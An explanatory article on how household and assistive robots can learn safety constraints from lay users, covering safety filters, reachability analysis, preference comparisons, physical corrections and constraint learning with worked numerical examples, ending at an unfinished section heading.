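# Teaching Household and Assistive Robots Safety Constraints through Lay User Feedback

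## What a safety constraint is and how a household robot enforces it

A household robot moves around a home doing physical work such as carrying, tidying or cleaning. An assistive robot does similar work for someone who finds a daily task hard because of age, illness or disability. Both share space with people and things people care about, so both need limits. Engineers can build some limits in at the factory, guided by safety standards, and a floor plan is enough to keep a robot from hitting walls. Other limits depend on the household. A rug and a bare floor look much the same to a sensor that measures shape, and only the owner can say that the rug was expensive. Yet most methods for controlling a robot safely assume that someone has specified every limit before the robot begins work, a gap that Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) take as their starting point in *Updating Robot Safety Representations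 Online from Natural Language Feedback*.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways for the person at home to supply the missing limits. That person is usually a lay user, someone who teaches or instructs a robot without training in robotics, programming or logic. A lay user might choose the better of two motions, push the robot's arm away, press stop, demonstrate the task, speak a rule or draw a line on a map. This feedback must be converted into a condition that a computer can check many times a second, and the conversion can go wrong in many ways.

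### A hot drink, a vase and a person in a chair

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to a table at the far end of the living room. A vase stands on the floor close to the shortest route, and someone is sitting in an armchair next to the table. Living rooms are already difficult for robots. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a post by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, mentions unpredictably placed objects, narrow paths between furniture, and a layout that keeps changing.

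The owner of this room would probably want at least three kinds of limit. The first sets an object or region to avoid, such as the vase, which the robot must not touch. The second sets a distance the robot must keep from the person, say half a metre, so the boundary moves whenever the person does. The third forbids an action only under a certain condition. The robot must never pass the cup over the person's lap while the tea is hot, but the same movement with an empty cup would be harmless.

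To work with any of these, the robot's software needs a description of the situation, called the state. It includes everything the software tracks about the robot and its surroundings at one instant, such as position, heading, and perhaps speed. An action is a command the robot can carry out at that instant, such as a forward speed and a rate of turn. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the robot passes through while doing a task.

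The robot's designers choose which variables go into its state, and this determines which limits it can represent. However carefully users teach the robot, it cannot learn a limit that depends on a variable missing from the state. Santos and colleagues' robot had a state of three numbers, two for its position on the floor and one for its heading. These are enough to express the rule about the vase, but not the rule about the tea, which depends on the pose of the arm, the position of the person's lap, and whether the hand is holding a hot cup.

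The task reward is a number that scores how well a trajectory does the job. Here it might be higher when the tea arrives sooner and less of it spills. A penalty lowers the score for unwanted behaviour, but the robot may accept the penalty if the task reward outweighs it, so a planner that only adds up scores can clip the vase to avoid a long detour. A safety constraint is a condition the robot must satisfy however much it would gain by breaking it. In practice the difference is easy to miss because the same obstacle can be treated both ways. In Santos and colleagues' experiments, the route planner received a high penalty for entering an obstacle, and in some runs a separate program also treated the obstacle as off limits.

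### Why the boundary is larger than the vase

The failure set contains the states in which the constraint is already broken, such as the robot touching the vase. Santos and colleagues define it as the failure set "in the human's mind", so the robot can only estimate it.

To stay safe, a robot has to act before it reaches the failure set. A robot moving fast ten centimetres from the vase has broken no rule yet, but it may already be unable to avoid hitting the vase. States like this and the failure set together make up the unsafe set, which contains every state from which the robot is no longer guaranteed to avoid failure. Control engineers also call this set the backward reachable tube because they compute it by working backwards in time from failure.

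Stopping distance shows how the two sets come apart. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a covers this distance before it stands still:

stopping distance = v² / 2a

If a robot brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 0.125 m to stop from 0.5 m/s and 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. The braking rate is only illustrative, but the speeds are the caps Santos and colleagues set for their physical robot and their simulation, respectively. Doubling the speed quadruples the depth of the strip of floor in front of the vase from which a robot heading straight at it cannot stop in time. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the faster robot travels another 0.2 m and needs 0.7 m in all.

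Hard braking would spill the tea, so a robot carrying a full cup may have to slow down gently. Decelerating at 0.25 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop from 1 m/s, which is most of the free floor in many living rooms. The unsafe set around the vase therefore depends on what the robot is carrying, even though the owner's rule about the vase stays the same.

A robot can steer away from an obstacle as well as brake, so a state is unsafe only if no combination of the two is sure to prevent a collision. Santos and colleagues' simulated robot could not go slower than 0.1 m/s, so it had to avoid obstacles by turning. Because their model also let the robot change speed instantly, it did not account for stopping distance. The margin around an obstacle came from the robot's limited turning rate and an allowance for disturbances such as poorly modelled tyre friction. Including the braking margin worked out above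 would require adding speed to the state.

The computer does all of this arithmetic. A lay user who says that the robot must not touch the vase has described the failure set and should not have to guess how many centimetres to add for momentum.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a program that checks each action the robot plans and replaces any that are unsafe. It sits between the motors and the planner, which computes how to get the tea to the table.

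The filter first needs a measure of clearance. For the vase this can be the distance from the robot's front edge to the vase, positive while there is a gap and zero or less once they touch. The safety value of a state is then the smallest clearance the robot will have at any later moment if it does its best to stay clear from now on and every disturbance works against it. For a robot heading straight at the vase, with braking as its only escape and no disturbance, the value has a simple form, where x is the present gap:

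safety value = x − v² / 2a

With a gap of 0.7 m, a speed of 1 m/s and maximum braking of 1 m/s², the value is 0.2, so the robot can stop with 20 cm left. With a gap of 0.4 m, the value is −0.1, so the robot would stop 10 cm too far, even at full braking. Halving the speed at the same 0.4 m gap raises the value to 0.275. States with negative values make up the unsafe set.

No such short formula exists when a robot turns, slips and faces several obstacles at once, as real robots do. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method Santos and colleagues use, computes the value for every state by treating the problem as a game between two players. One picks the robot's actions and tries to keep the clearance high, while the other picks disturbances, within stated bounds, and tries to push the robot into the failure set. The calculation starts with the current clearance at each state and works backwards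 through time, computing at each step what the best action achieves against the worst disturbance, until the values stop changing. Much of the method's appeal is that it can handle irregularly shaped obstacles and limits on how sharply the robot can turn.

If the robot's state has a safety value above zero, the filter passes the planner's action through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a backup action, the command that most raises the safety value under the worst disturbance. The robot heading for the vase would brake, though one that can swerve might turn away instead. Santos and colleagues set the switching threshold slightly above zero to allow for network and motor delays. With the numbers above, a 0.2-second delay at 1 m/s would use up the entire 20 cm margin the robot seemed to have.

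Because the rule depends only on the state, it works with any planner. This has become more attractive as planners have turned into large neural networks. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) that takes in camera images, fingertip touch and joint positions and outputs commands for every joint, from the legs to individual fingers. Nobody can read through such a network and find the part that keeps the robot away from the vase, but a separate check placed after the network would make that unnecessary.

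A common way to compute the safety value is to lay a grid over all possible states, but the grid quickly becomes too large. With 100 steps for each variable in the state, a floor robot with three variables needs a million grid points. Six variables would take a trillion, and a humanoid holding a cup has many more than six. Neural networks can approximate the value when the grid is too large, but an approximate value gives a weaker safety guarantee than an exact one.

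The filter's safety guarantee depends on three pieces of knowledge. The filter needs the failure set, because it does not protect a vase that is missing from that set. It also needs the robot's dynamics, meaning the relation between commands and the resulting motion, with realistic bounds on disturbances. If the calculation assumes braking at 1 m/s² but a slippery floor allows only half that, a robot travelling at 1 m/s needs a full metre to stop and has allowed for only half a metre. Finally, the filter needs the robot's position, because an error of 15 cm in the wrong direction exceeds the entire stopping distance at 0.5 m/s.

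People are harder to protect than vases because they move. In the one second the faster robot takes to brake, a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers a metre. Even a stopped robot cannot stay half a metre away from a person who keeps walking, so a distance rule has to specify whether the robot breaks it when the person is the one approaching. Santos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot and the person do not expect to touch, which is reasonable for a cart that drives around a rug but not for a robot that has to hand someone a cup.

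### From the user's mind to the living-room floor

A limit that a user has in mind goes through several steps before it affects what the robot does. The user expresses the limit through feedback, and the robot stores a constraint based on that feedback. Grounding then links the words or marks in the constraint to an object or region that the robot's sensors detect. Enforcement, by a filter or some other means, turns the grounded constraint into permitted and forbidden actions. The robot's actions then produce the physical outcome, which is what the user cares about.

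Santos and colleagues' system carries out the whole sequence with spoken or typed rules. The robot stores the user's commands, and an image-recognition model draws boxes around the matching objects in the camera image. The system then uses depth readings to convert each box into a patch of floor, which the filter adds to its failure set before updating the safety values. Other kinds of feedback replace the early steps and can leave the filter unchanged.

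An error at any step defeats the protection. The owner may forget to mention a vase because they are so used to walking around it. Or they may push the robot's arm away from the vase, and the software stores a rule about keeping the arm high instead of one about the vase. Even if the stored rule is right, the camera may mistake an umbrella stand for the vase, or someone may have moved the vase since the robot last mapped the room. If all of that is correct, a filter that overestimates how quickly the robot can brake still lets it approach too fast. The gripper can also slip and spill hot tea on someone, even if the robot's path was faultless.

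An error in any of the five conversions can make the robot enforce the wrong constraint, even if the other four are right. If each conversion were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right about 77% of the time. A precise filter can hide an early mistake, because a robot that consistently avoids the wrong object, such as the umbrella stand, still looks careful. A constraint can also be over-conservative, forbidding safe behaviour as well as unsafe behaviour, for instance by closing off half the room to protect one vase. The robot then breaks nothing but can't deliver the tea, which gives the owner a reason to switch the constraint off.

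### Who the users are, and what robots they have in late 2026

The most obvious lay user is the robot's owner. Older people and disabled people are another large group, and some of them will find particular kinds of feedback hard or impossible. A person with weak arms cannot push a robot aside, and one with impaired speech may not be able to get a spoken rule across. Care workers are lay users who set limits on behalf of somebody else. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee pots down the corridors and residents ask them for water to take with their pills. The person who chooses the limits there may well not be a resident.

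The scene is still some way off. Rachman and colleagues estimate that roughly 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. But they call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy" and say the core need is reliability. They point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day if it acted as intended 99% of the time.

The humanoid robot closest to reaching ordinary homes is probably NEO, from the robotics company 1X, which opened pre-orders and promised the first home shipments in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, NEO is priced at $20,000, or $499 a month, and robots from the new factory were to undergo internal and home testing before any reached customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* says 1X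 aims to make the first private deliveries by the end of 2026. It is unclear how independently NEO will work in homes. The Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), published in late October, describes NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The Robot Report described a more limited role for operators in 1X's launch plan, under which owners could book one to remotely guide the robot through chores it did not yet know.

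Figure has the most striking recent evidence of robots working alone in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there "without any new training". 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* explains that Figure had already trained the robots on the three chores (picking up toys, making a bed and folding towels) with data from other places, so only the homes and the objects in them were new. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), compared with 9% for the same robots without prior training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour.

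That is a big increase on a strict test, in which a half-finished chore earned no credit and a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The score can't be converted into a rate of unsafe acts, because a trial that a supervisor had to stop counts the same as one that left a toy on the carpet. It also measures how well a robot does chores, and a robot can fold a towel well without being able to learn that it must keep away from the vase.

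NEO has one restriction of that kind. The Robot Report mentions "no go" zones in the home that the robot will never enter, and presents them as a privacy feature alongside face blurring. Such a zone could protect the vase if the vase stays in place. It could not keep the robot at least half a metre from a moving person, or make a rule depend on whether the tea is hot. When a remote operator is controlling the robot, the zone would also have to block the operator's commands to enter it. A filter can do this in principle, because it checks a human's commands the same way it checks a planner's.

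## Preference feedback: choosing between robot motions

Most people would struggle to say how many centimetres a robot should leave between a cup of tea and a vase, but they can watch two motions and say which they like better. Preference learning relies on that ability. In a preference comparison, the robot shows the user two trajectories for the same task, on a screen or with its own arm, and the user picks the better one. The software adjusts a score so that the chosen trajectory ranks higher, then shows another pair. After the last comparison, a planner searches for the trajectory with the highest score.

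### How a choice becomes a score

The score is usually built from features, measurable properties of a trajectory that the designers expect people to care about. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, taught a robot arm to reach for a goal past a box. Their features were the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. Each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

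score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The designers supply the features, and the user's choices determine the weights. The robot cannot learn a preference about anything the features don't measure, just as it cannot learn about a variable missing from the state.

People make mistakes, especially when two motions are nearly as good as each other, so the software needs a rule for how often a user will pick the higher-scoring one. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

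P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two motions have equal scores, the predicted probability of choosing either one is 0.5. If one scores higher, the predicted probability of choosing it is 0.73 for a difference of 1 and 0.95 for a difference of 3.

Suppose an owner dislikes the robot driving over an expensive rug, and the software starts with two equally likely guesses, that crossing the rug costs 2 points or 4. The robot shows one route across the rug and a detour that costs 3 points in lost time. If the rug costs 4, the detour scores 1 point higher and the owner picks it with probability 0.73. If the rug costs 2, the detour scores 1 point lower and the probability is 0.27. The owner picks the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies each guess by the probability it gave to that answer and rescales, so the probability that the rug costs 4 becomes:

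0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second answer of the same kind raises it to 0.88. A contrary answer then returns it to 0.73, so one mistaken answer has a limited effect. Bıyık and colleagues' software makes the same calculation over a large sample of possible weights instead of two guesses.

### Picking the next pair

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so pairs drawn at random waste the user's patience. An older selection method, volume removal, looks for pairs whose answer the software cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical motions are a perfect solution by that standard, since the user can only guess. They proposed maximising information gain instead:

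information gain = software's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty when answering

In the rug example, the software starts with one bit of uncertainty. Even if it knew the true cost, the owner's answer would be only 73% predictable. That leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty on the owner's side, so the question yields only 0.16 bits of information. If the robot instead shows three crossings of the rug against a detour three times as long, the score difference triples, the owner's uncertainty falls to 0.28 bits, and the question yields 0.72 bits.

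Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people using two simulators and 12 people watching a real arm. Each answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. The information-gain method also has a rule for when to stop asking questions, which applies once the best remaining question is worth less than the user's time.

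Waiting is part of that burden. In another of their studies, which used volume removal, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes generating several questions at once. *APReL* (2021), a software library, collects the main rules for selecting questions and lists later variants, such as picking the best of several motions.

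### The Cornell knife and the Delft tomatoes

An earlier line of work started from the robot's own proposal. At Cornell University, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied coactive learning to robot arms. The user does not have to find the best motion, only one slightly better than the robot's. The update is a subtraction:

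new weights = old weights + features of the improved motion − features of the proposed motion

If the robot proposes carrying a knife 0.2 m from a person and the user's version keeps it 0.6 m away, the weight on distance rises by 0.4.

The best-known demonstration is set at a grocery checkout. In the video that accompanies Tech Briefs' *Robot Learns Context-Driven User Preferences & How to Safely Handle a Knife*, a two-armed Baxter robot first passes a knife very close to a person, and after three rounds of feedback keeps it at a distance. Only the second round was a choice between motions, in which the user moved the third-ranked trajectory to the top of the list. The other two were corrections, in which the user pushed the arm away from the person (first round) and rotated the knife (third round).

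The full study, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), had five students train Baxter on ten checkout tasks. Each task took about three re-rankings, two arm corrections and 5.5 minutes. Two more students, who already knew the software, trained another robot on household tasks. In a separate test against expert ratings of checkout motions near people, the learned ranking scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and hand-written rules scored 0.33. The learned ranking did well partly because of its features, which included labels such as sharp, hot, fragile and liquid. The researchers supplied those labels, so the robot did not have to recognise a knife as sharp.

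In the Delft University of Technology study, *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) used almost the same update. They asked 14 people, six of whom had robot-arm experience, to teach an arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. Participants guided the arm through the whole motion, and the software compared that motion with the robot's plan. Most were satisfied after one demonstration, and participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds interacting with the robot.

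In a second experiment, the researchers prescribed three preferences: stay high, keep far from the obstacle, and pass on the side nearer the robot. Participants rated the learned motion above decoys that satisfied only two of the three. The learned motions still differed from the participants' own by about 15 cm on average in each of the three layouts. That is close enough for a matter of style, but an arm passing a vase could easily have only 15 cm of clearance.

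Both projects produced a score, and much of the research that followed asks whether a score can protect anything.

### Why the robot still crosses the rug

Suppose the learning has gone perfectly. Crossing the rug carries a penalty of 4 points and the detour a penalty of 3, so the robot takes the detour. If someone then moves the sofa and the detour's penalty rises to 5, the robot will cross the rug, because that now has the smaller penalty. The software is working correctly, since it learned a trade-off between crossing the rug and taking extra time. If the owner meant that the robot should never cross the rug, a score of this kind cannot record that. A constraint would keep the robot on the detour whether the penalty was 5 or 50, and would make it stop if furniture blocked the detour.

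Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, showed the same effect in a driving simulator. They gave a car the goal of holding its speed and expressed rules, such as keeping away from other cars, either as penalties or as constraints. Both worked on an open road. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with penalties tried to go through them to keep its speed, while the car with constraints stopped. When the goal changed to pulling over, the same penalties were so strong that the car failed to pull over. Unlike the constraints, the penalties had to be reweighted for each situation.

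Penalties can also make real robots too cautious. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' tests, some robots had learned, in this case from demonstrations, to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When the box stood closer than in training, the arm did not try to reach the goal.

The user's choices don't justify making the rug penalty enormous, though that would be an obvious fix. If an owner always chooses a detour with a penalty of 3, their choices show only that the rug penalty should probably be higher than 3. An engineer who sets it to a million has decided for the owner that avoiding the rug is a constraint.

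Large weights also distort the rest of the score. Avaei and colleagues set a collision penalty by hand and found that a strong learned preference for staying close to an object could outweigh it, so that the best-scoring motion briefly hit something. Raising the collision weight only partly solved this, because past a certain point it interfered with the preferences. Their planner treated the edges of the workspace as hard constraints, which no preference could override.

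### What it takes to learn a limit

That last arrangement is the simplest way to combine preferences with safety. A fixed constraint, or a filter like the one Santos and colleagues used, rules out unsafe motions, and the robot uses the learned score to choose among the rest. This works whenever someone can state the limit in advance.

Learning the limit itself from choices is harder because a choice shows which motion a user prefers but not whether either is acceptable. A user who prefers passing 20 cm from the vase to passing 10 cm may consider both far too close. The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between trajectory scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged.

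One answer is to ask for a safety label as well. In the method of Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the user picks the better of two trajectories and also marks each as safe or unsafe. The label works as one more comparison, against an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost the software sets to zero:

P(user marks the trajectory safe) = 1 / (1 + e^cost)

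A trajectory with a cost of −1 then has a 0.73 chance of a "safe" label, and one with a cost of +1 has a 0.27 chance.

Li and colleagues found that this still underestimates danger. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in trouble a moment later, so a few runs are far worse than the rest. A standard model can correctly sort safe runs from unsafe ones and still underestimate how bad the worst runs are. To correct this, they train the model to assign unsafe runs a cost well above zero instead of just above it.

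In a simulated task with a cost limit of 20, a robot trained with the standard model had an average cost of 26.97, and one trained with the new method averaged 18.50. Across six such tasks, robots trained with the standard model exceeded the limit in five, and those trained with the new method never did. A rival method kept the cost to 8.20 in the first task but earned a quarter of the reward, a sign that its constraint was too conservative.

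These limits apply to an average, so single runs can exceed them, and a limit of 20 allows some collisions. The method improves on a plain penalty, but it does not guarantee that the robot will never touch the vase. It also assumes that users never give a wrong or inconsistent answer.

Lindner and colleagues learn a limit from yes-or-no answers about whether a way of driving is acceptable. Their algorithm needed about 100,000 answers to guarantee the right result, or about 1,000 with a shortcut that gives up the guarantee. At ten seconds per answer, the full method would take about 278 hours and the shortcut nearly three. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, could answer in the user's place, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* notes that such models have already supplied preferences for learning scores. But without information from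 the owner, a model cannot identify which rug was expensive.

Another difficulty is that people don't separate safety from convenience when they choose. An owner might choose the detour to protect the rug or because the robot is noisy on the floorboards. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier methods need the two separated beforehand, for instance through different types of label, whereas real preferences mix them in unknown proportions. Even a clear "unsafe" label on a whole trajectory doesn't show which moment was unsafe. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating how much each step contributed to the violation.

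### Putting a price on the rules people draw

Preferences can also help after the user has stated the rules. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, had participants draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated industrial site, then used comparisons to find out which rules the participants would relax and what they would want in return. The rules were one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid, and reduced-speed zones.

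The software first treats every rule as strict and plans routes that obey them all. It then shows the user the current route for a trip beside a faster or otherwise different one, listing each route's duration and the rules it breaks. Every rule has a hidden penalty, measured in time. Suppose the route that follows every rule takes 60 seconds and a shortcut through an avoidance area takes 45. If the user accepts the shortcut, the penalty for breaking that rule is at most 15 seconds. If they refuse a later shortcut that saves 8 seconds, the penalty is between 8 and 15 seconds. The software asks about the trip where the alternative could save the most time, and stops after 20 questions.

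Of the 31 participants, 24 were from the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty. Ten had used the system once before, and six had some background in robot motion or urban planning. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21. All but one then accepted at least one route that broke their own rules or made less use of their roads. Participants chose the alternative route in 44% of the questions, and at least once for 62% of the trips they were shown.

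Before users answered the questions, their rules made trips take 1.81 times as long as trips without rules. Afterwards, the ratio fell to 1.55, which made trips about 14% shorter. The spread between users roughly halved, and trips improved most for users whose rules had slowed the robot most. The robot also became somewhat less predictable, because it had more routes to choose from.

The result suggests that people draw rules without seeing their drawbacks, and almost half the participants asked to edit their rules during the questions. It is less clear how well the result applies to homes. Most participants came from technical settings, though not necessarily robotics, and the researchers told them that the robot already avoided obstacles, so the rules were largely about orderly traffic. An owner may well let a robot cross a rug to save half a minute, but a rule against carrying hot tea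 over someone's lap should not be negotiable. A home version would need a way to exempt such rules from the questions.

A user's answer about one route changes the penalty for breaking a rule on every route, including ones the user has never seen. An owner who lets the robot cut across the rug to fetch a phone could later find it crossing with a full cup, because the penalty depends on the zone, not on what the robot is carrying.

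Twenty questions were enough because the system treats each answer as certain, but this also means a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weight. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain, and lesser inconsistencies would have gone unnoticed. The researchers have since proposed a version that allows for errors and tested it in simulation.

### Bad pairs and rare hazards

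Some of Wilde and colleagues' participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad options. Others rejected a route that broke both a minor rule and a major one, and the software could not tell that they would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which the user must choose between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards.

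That paper filters out absurd motions by showing only those that are the best available under some plausible set of weights. Bıyık and colleagues offer an "About Equal" button, which spares the user an arbitrary choice but does not distinguish two good motions from two terrible ones. Li and colleagues' safety labels make that distinction, because the user can mark both motions as unsafe. Jain and colleagues let the user move the arm when every motion at the top of the list is bad, so the user is not limited to the motions the robot offers.

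The more serious objection is that the comparisons can miss rare hazards. If one motion in a thousand carries the cup over a child, 20 random pairs have about a 4% chance of including such a motion. Choosing pairs for information gain improves the odds only if the scene contains a child and a feature measures the danger. Otherwise, the model includes no uncertainty about this hazard for a comparison to reduce.

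Simulation lets a user judge a dangerous motion on a screen without anyone being near the robot. In Jain and colleagues' work, users previewed motions this way before the robot carried them out. Designers could also stage hazards, such as a child in the armchair while the gripper holds a full cup, but only hazards they have thought of. A hazard that nobody anticipated will appear when the robot is already moving, and the user will then have to push the robot away or stop it.

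## Corrections and stop signals during a task

A person can correct or stop a robot while it is moving, as well as judge its motion afterwards. A correction is a push, steering command or remark that changes what the robot is doing. A stop signal is a user halting the robot, which the software treats as evidence that the robot's state is unsafe or about to be. People give both when they can see something going wrong, so this feedback is more likely than a random comparison to concern a real hazard. They also give it in a hurry, and the software has to infer what they meant from a shove or a button press.

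### Reading a push as evidence

Most robot arms that work near people give way when pushed. They usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. If an arm is carrying tea too close to a vase, the owner can push it away, but it returns to the planned path when they let go.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which builds on conference papers from 2017 and 2018, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued that people usually push a robot for a reason. A push is then evidence that both the robot's plan and the score that produced it are wrong. Their software bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push, moving the point the person touched and its neighbours, and treats the result as the motion the person wanted. It then updates the weights much as Jain and colleagues' software did, by adding the difference in features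 between the bent and planned trajectories, multiplied by a learning rate.

The robot replans the rest of the task with the new weights. Because it has changed the weight on distance from obstacles, pushing the robot away from the first obstacle also makes it keep farther from the second. In a user study, participants taught a seven-jointed arm this way during a task, and they preferred it to an arm that did not learn.

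Pushes are imprecise, though. Suppose an owner pushes the arm down because it is carrying the tea too high, and accidentally tilts the cup. The height feature falls by 0.2 and the tilt feature rises by 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the software makes the same changes to their weights, so the robot learns that tilting a full cup is good. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct one feature and update only the most likely one, which here is height. This fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one, because the software then updates only the feature changed by accident.

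A person may also need several pushes to get one point across. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot interpret a series of pushes together instead of treating each one separately.

### Why the size of a push is unreliable

The size of that update depends on how far the person moved the arm. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) showed that the range of helpful corrections shrinks as the robot improves, so people easily over-correct when it is nearly right. Suppose the cup is 10 cm too close to the vase, and being too far away is as bad as being too close. Any push away from the vase of less than 20 cm helps. Once the cup is only 2 cm from where the owner wants it, a 5 cm push makes things worse.

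The direction of the push stays easy to get right however close the robot is to the desired motion. Whether the cup is 10 cm or 2 cm too close to the vase, "away from the vase" is correct, and so is any direction within 90 degrees of the best one, which is half of all possible directions. Jin and colleagues built a learning method that uses the direction of a correction and ignores its size. In a user study with two games, it succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than methods that use size.

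All these methods learn a score, so the robot can still risk the vase for a shorter route. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used only the directions of corrections, but to learn a constraint instead of a score.

### How directions can teach a constraint

The robot plans by model predictive control (MPC), which means that it computes a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. The constraint is a weighted sum of features:

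constraint value = fixed term + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

A plan is safe if this value is zero or less. The fixed term has no weight to learn, because doubling every term in the sum would leave the boundary in the same place. The margin is the amount by which the value lies below zero, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost − b × ln(margin)

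As the margin approaches zero, the last term grows without limit, so saving time can never outweigh crossing the boundary, whereas it could with an ordinary penalty. b determines how early the robot starts to hold back from the boundary.

The software has to find the user's weights, and Xie and colleagues make three assumptions about how people correct robots. On average, corrections make the robot safer. People step in before the robot has broken the limit, since steering a car after it has crashed is useless. And the closer the robot gets to the limit, the more people care about safety compared with the task. Together these mean that a correction should lower the total cost as calculated with the user's own weights. For a small step in the direction of the correction, that gives:

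added task cost ≤ b × added margin / present margin

The software can calculate the task cost, but both margins depend on the user's unknown weights. It discards any weights that break the inequality, because the correction would make no sense under them. It also discards weights that give a present margin of zero or less, because the user is assumed to have acted in time.

### A worked example with two weights

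Suppose the owner wants the robot to slow down as it brings the tea towards the armchair. The constraint has two features, closeness to the chair and speed, both in arbitrary units:

constraint value = −3 + w₁ × closeness + w₂ × speed

The owner's weights are 0.6 and 1, which allow a speed of 3 when closeness is 0 and only 0.6 when closeness is 4. (Xie and colleagues used the same numbers for a simulated pendulum, with angle in place of closeness.)

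The robot starts with a hypothesis space, the set of all constraints it can represent. In this example, the space contains every pair of weights between −6 and 2, a square with an area of 64. The robot first guesses the centre, (−2, −2), which wrongly implies that going faster and closer is safer. At a closeness of 1 and a speed of 1, it calculates its margin as 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

The owner now signals "slower". At the next instant, slowing down changes the speed but not yet the closeness, so each unit of slowing adds w₂ to the margin. Under the robot's guess, that is −2. The robot's plan was already the best one under its guess, which means that a tiny change leaves the total cost the same and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The added task cost must therefore be b × (−2/7). With the owner's unknown weights on the right-hand side, and b cancelled, the inequality becomes:

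−2/7 ≤ w₂ / (3 − w₁ − w₂)

which simplifies to:

2w₁ − 5w₂ ≤ 6

This line runs through the robot's guess and cuts the square in half. The owner's weights give −3.8, so they are in the half that the robot keeps. The second condition, that the margin was still positive, requires w₁ + w₂ < 3, which removes a corner with an area of 0.5. After one word from the owner, the remaining area is 31.5, down from 64.

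### Choosing the next guess and counting corrections

Every cut passes through the robot's current guess. If that guess is near the edge of the space, an unlucky correction might remove very little of the space, so the robot guesses near the middle. The exact centre of mass is hard to compute when there are many weights, so Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipse (or ellipsoid, in higher dimensions) that fits inside the remaining space. When they tried random points instead, the robot needed about as many corrections, but the computation was about 25% slower and the number of corrections varied more.

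With r weights, their theory holds that each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. Learning must end before the space becomes smaller than the set of weights the user would accept, which gives a limit:

maximum corrections = ln(acceptable volume / starting volume) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

In the example, acceptable weights lie within 0.02 of the owner's, a circle with an area of 0.00126. Halving an area of 64 until it is that small takes 15.6 steps, so the limit is 16 corrections. The paper gives 17.28, apparently because its calculation left out the π in the circle's area. With only two weights, neither limit is quite guaranteed, because a line through the centre of a triangle can leave five ninths of its area instead of half. In the pendulum test, all ten runs finished within 17 corrections.

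The method can also detect when its hypothesis space, the starting square, doesn't contain the user's weights. In that case, the cuts push the guess towards the edge, and the software reports a failure if the final guess is almost touching it. Xie and colleagues tested this by limiting both weights to between −1 and 0.8, which excludes the true speed weight of 1. The software stopped with a warning after seven corrections.

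This certificate is useful, but its proof assumes that some weights outside the square would fit. It doesn't cover an owner whose rule depends on whether the tea is hot when no feature measures heat, because then no weights fit. A guess near the edge is also an ambiguous warning sign, because the right answer may be there.

### What happened when people did the correcting

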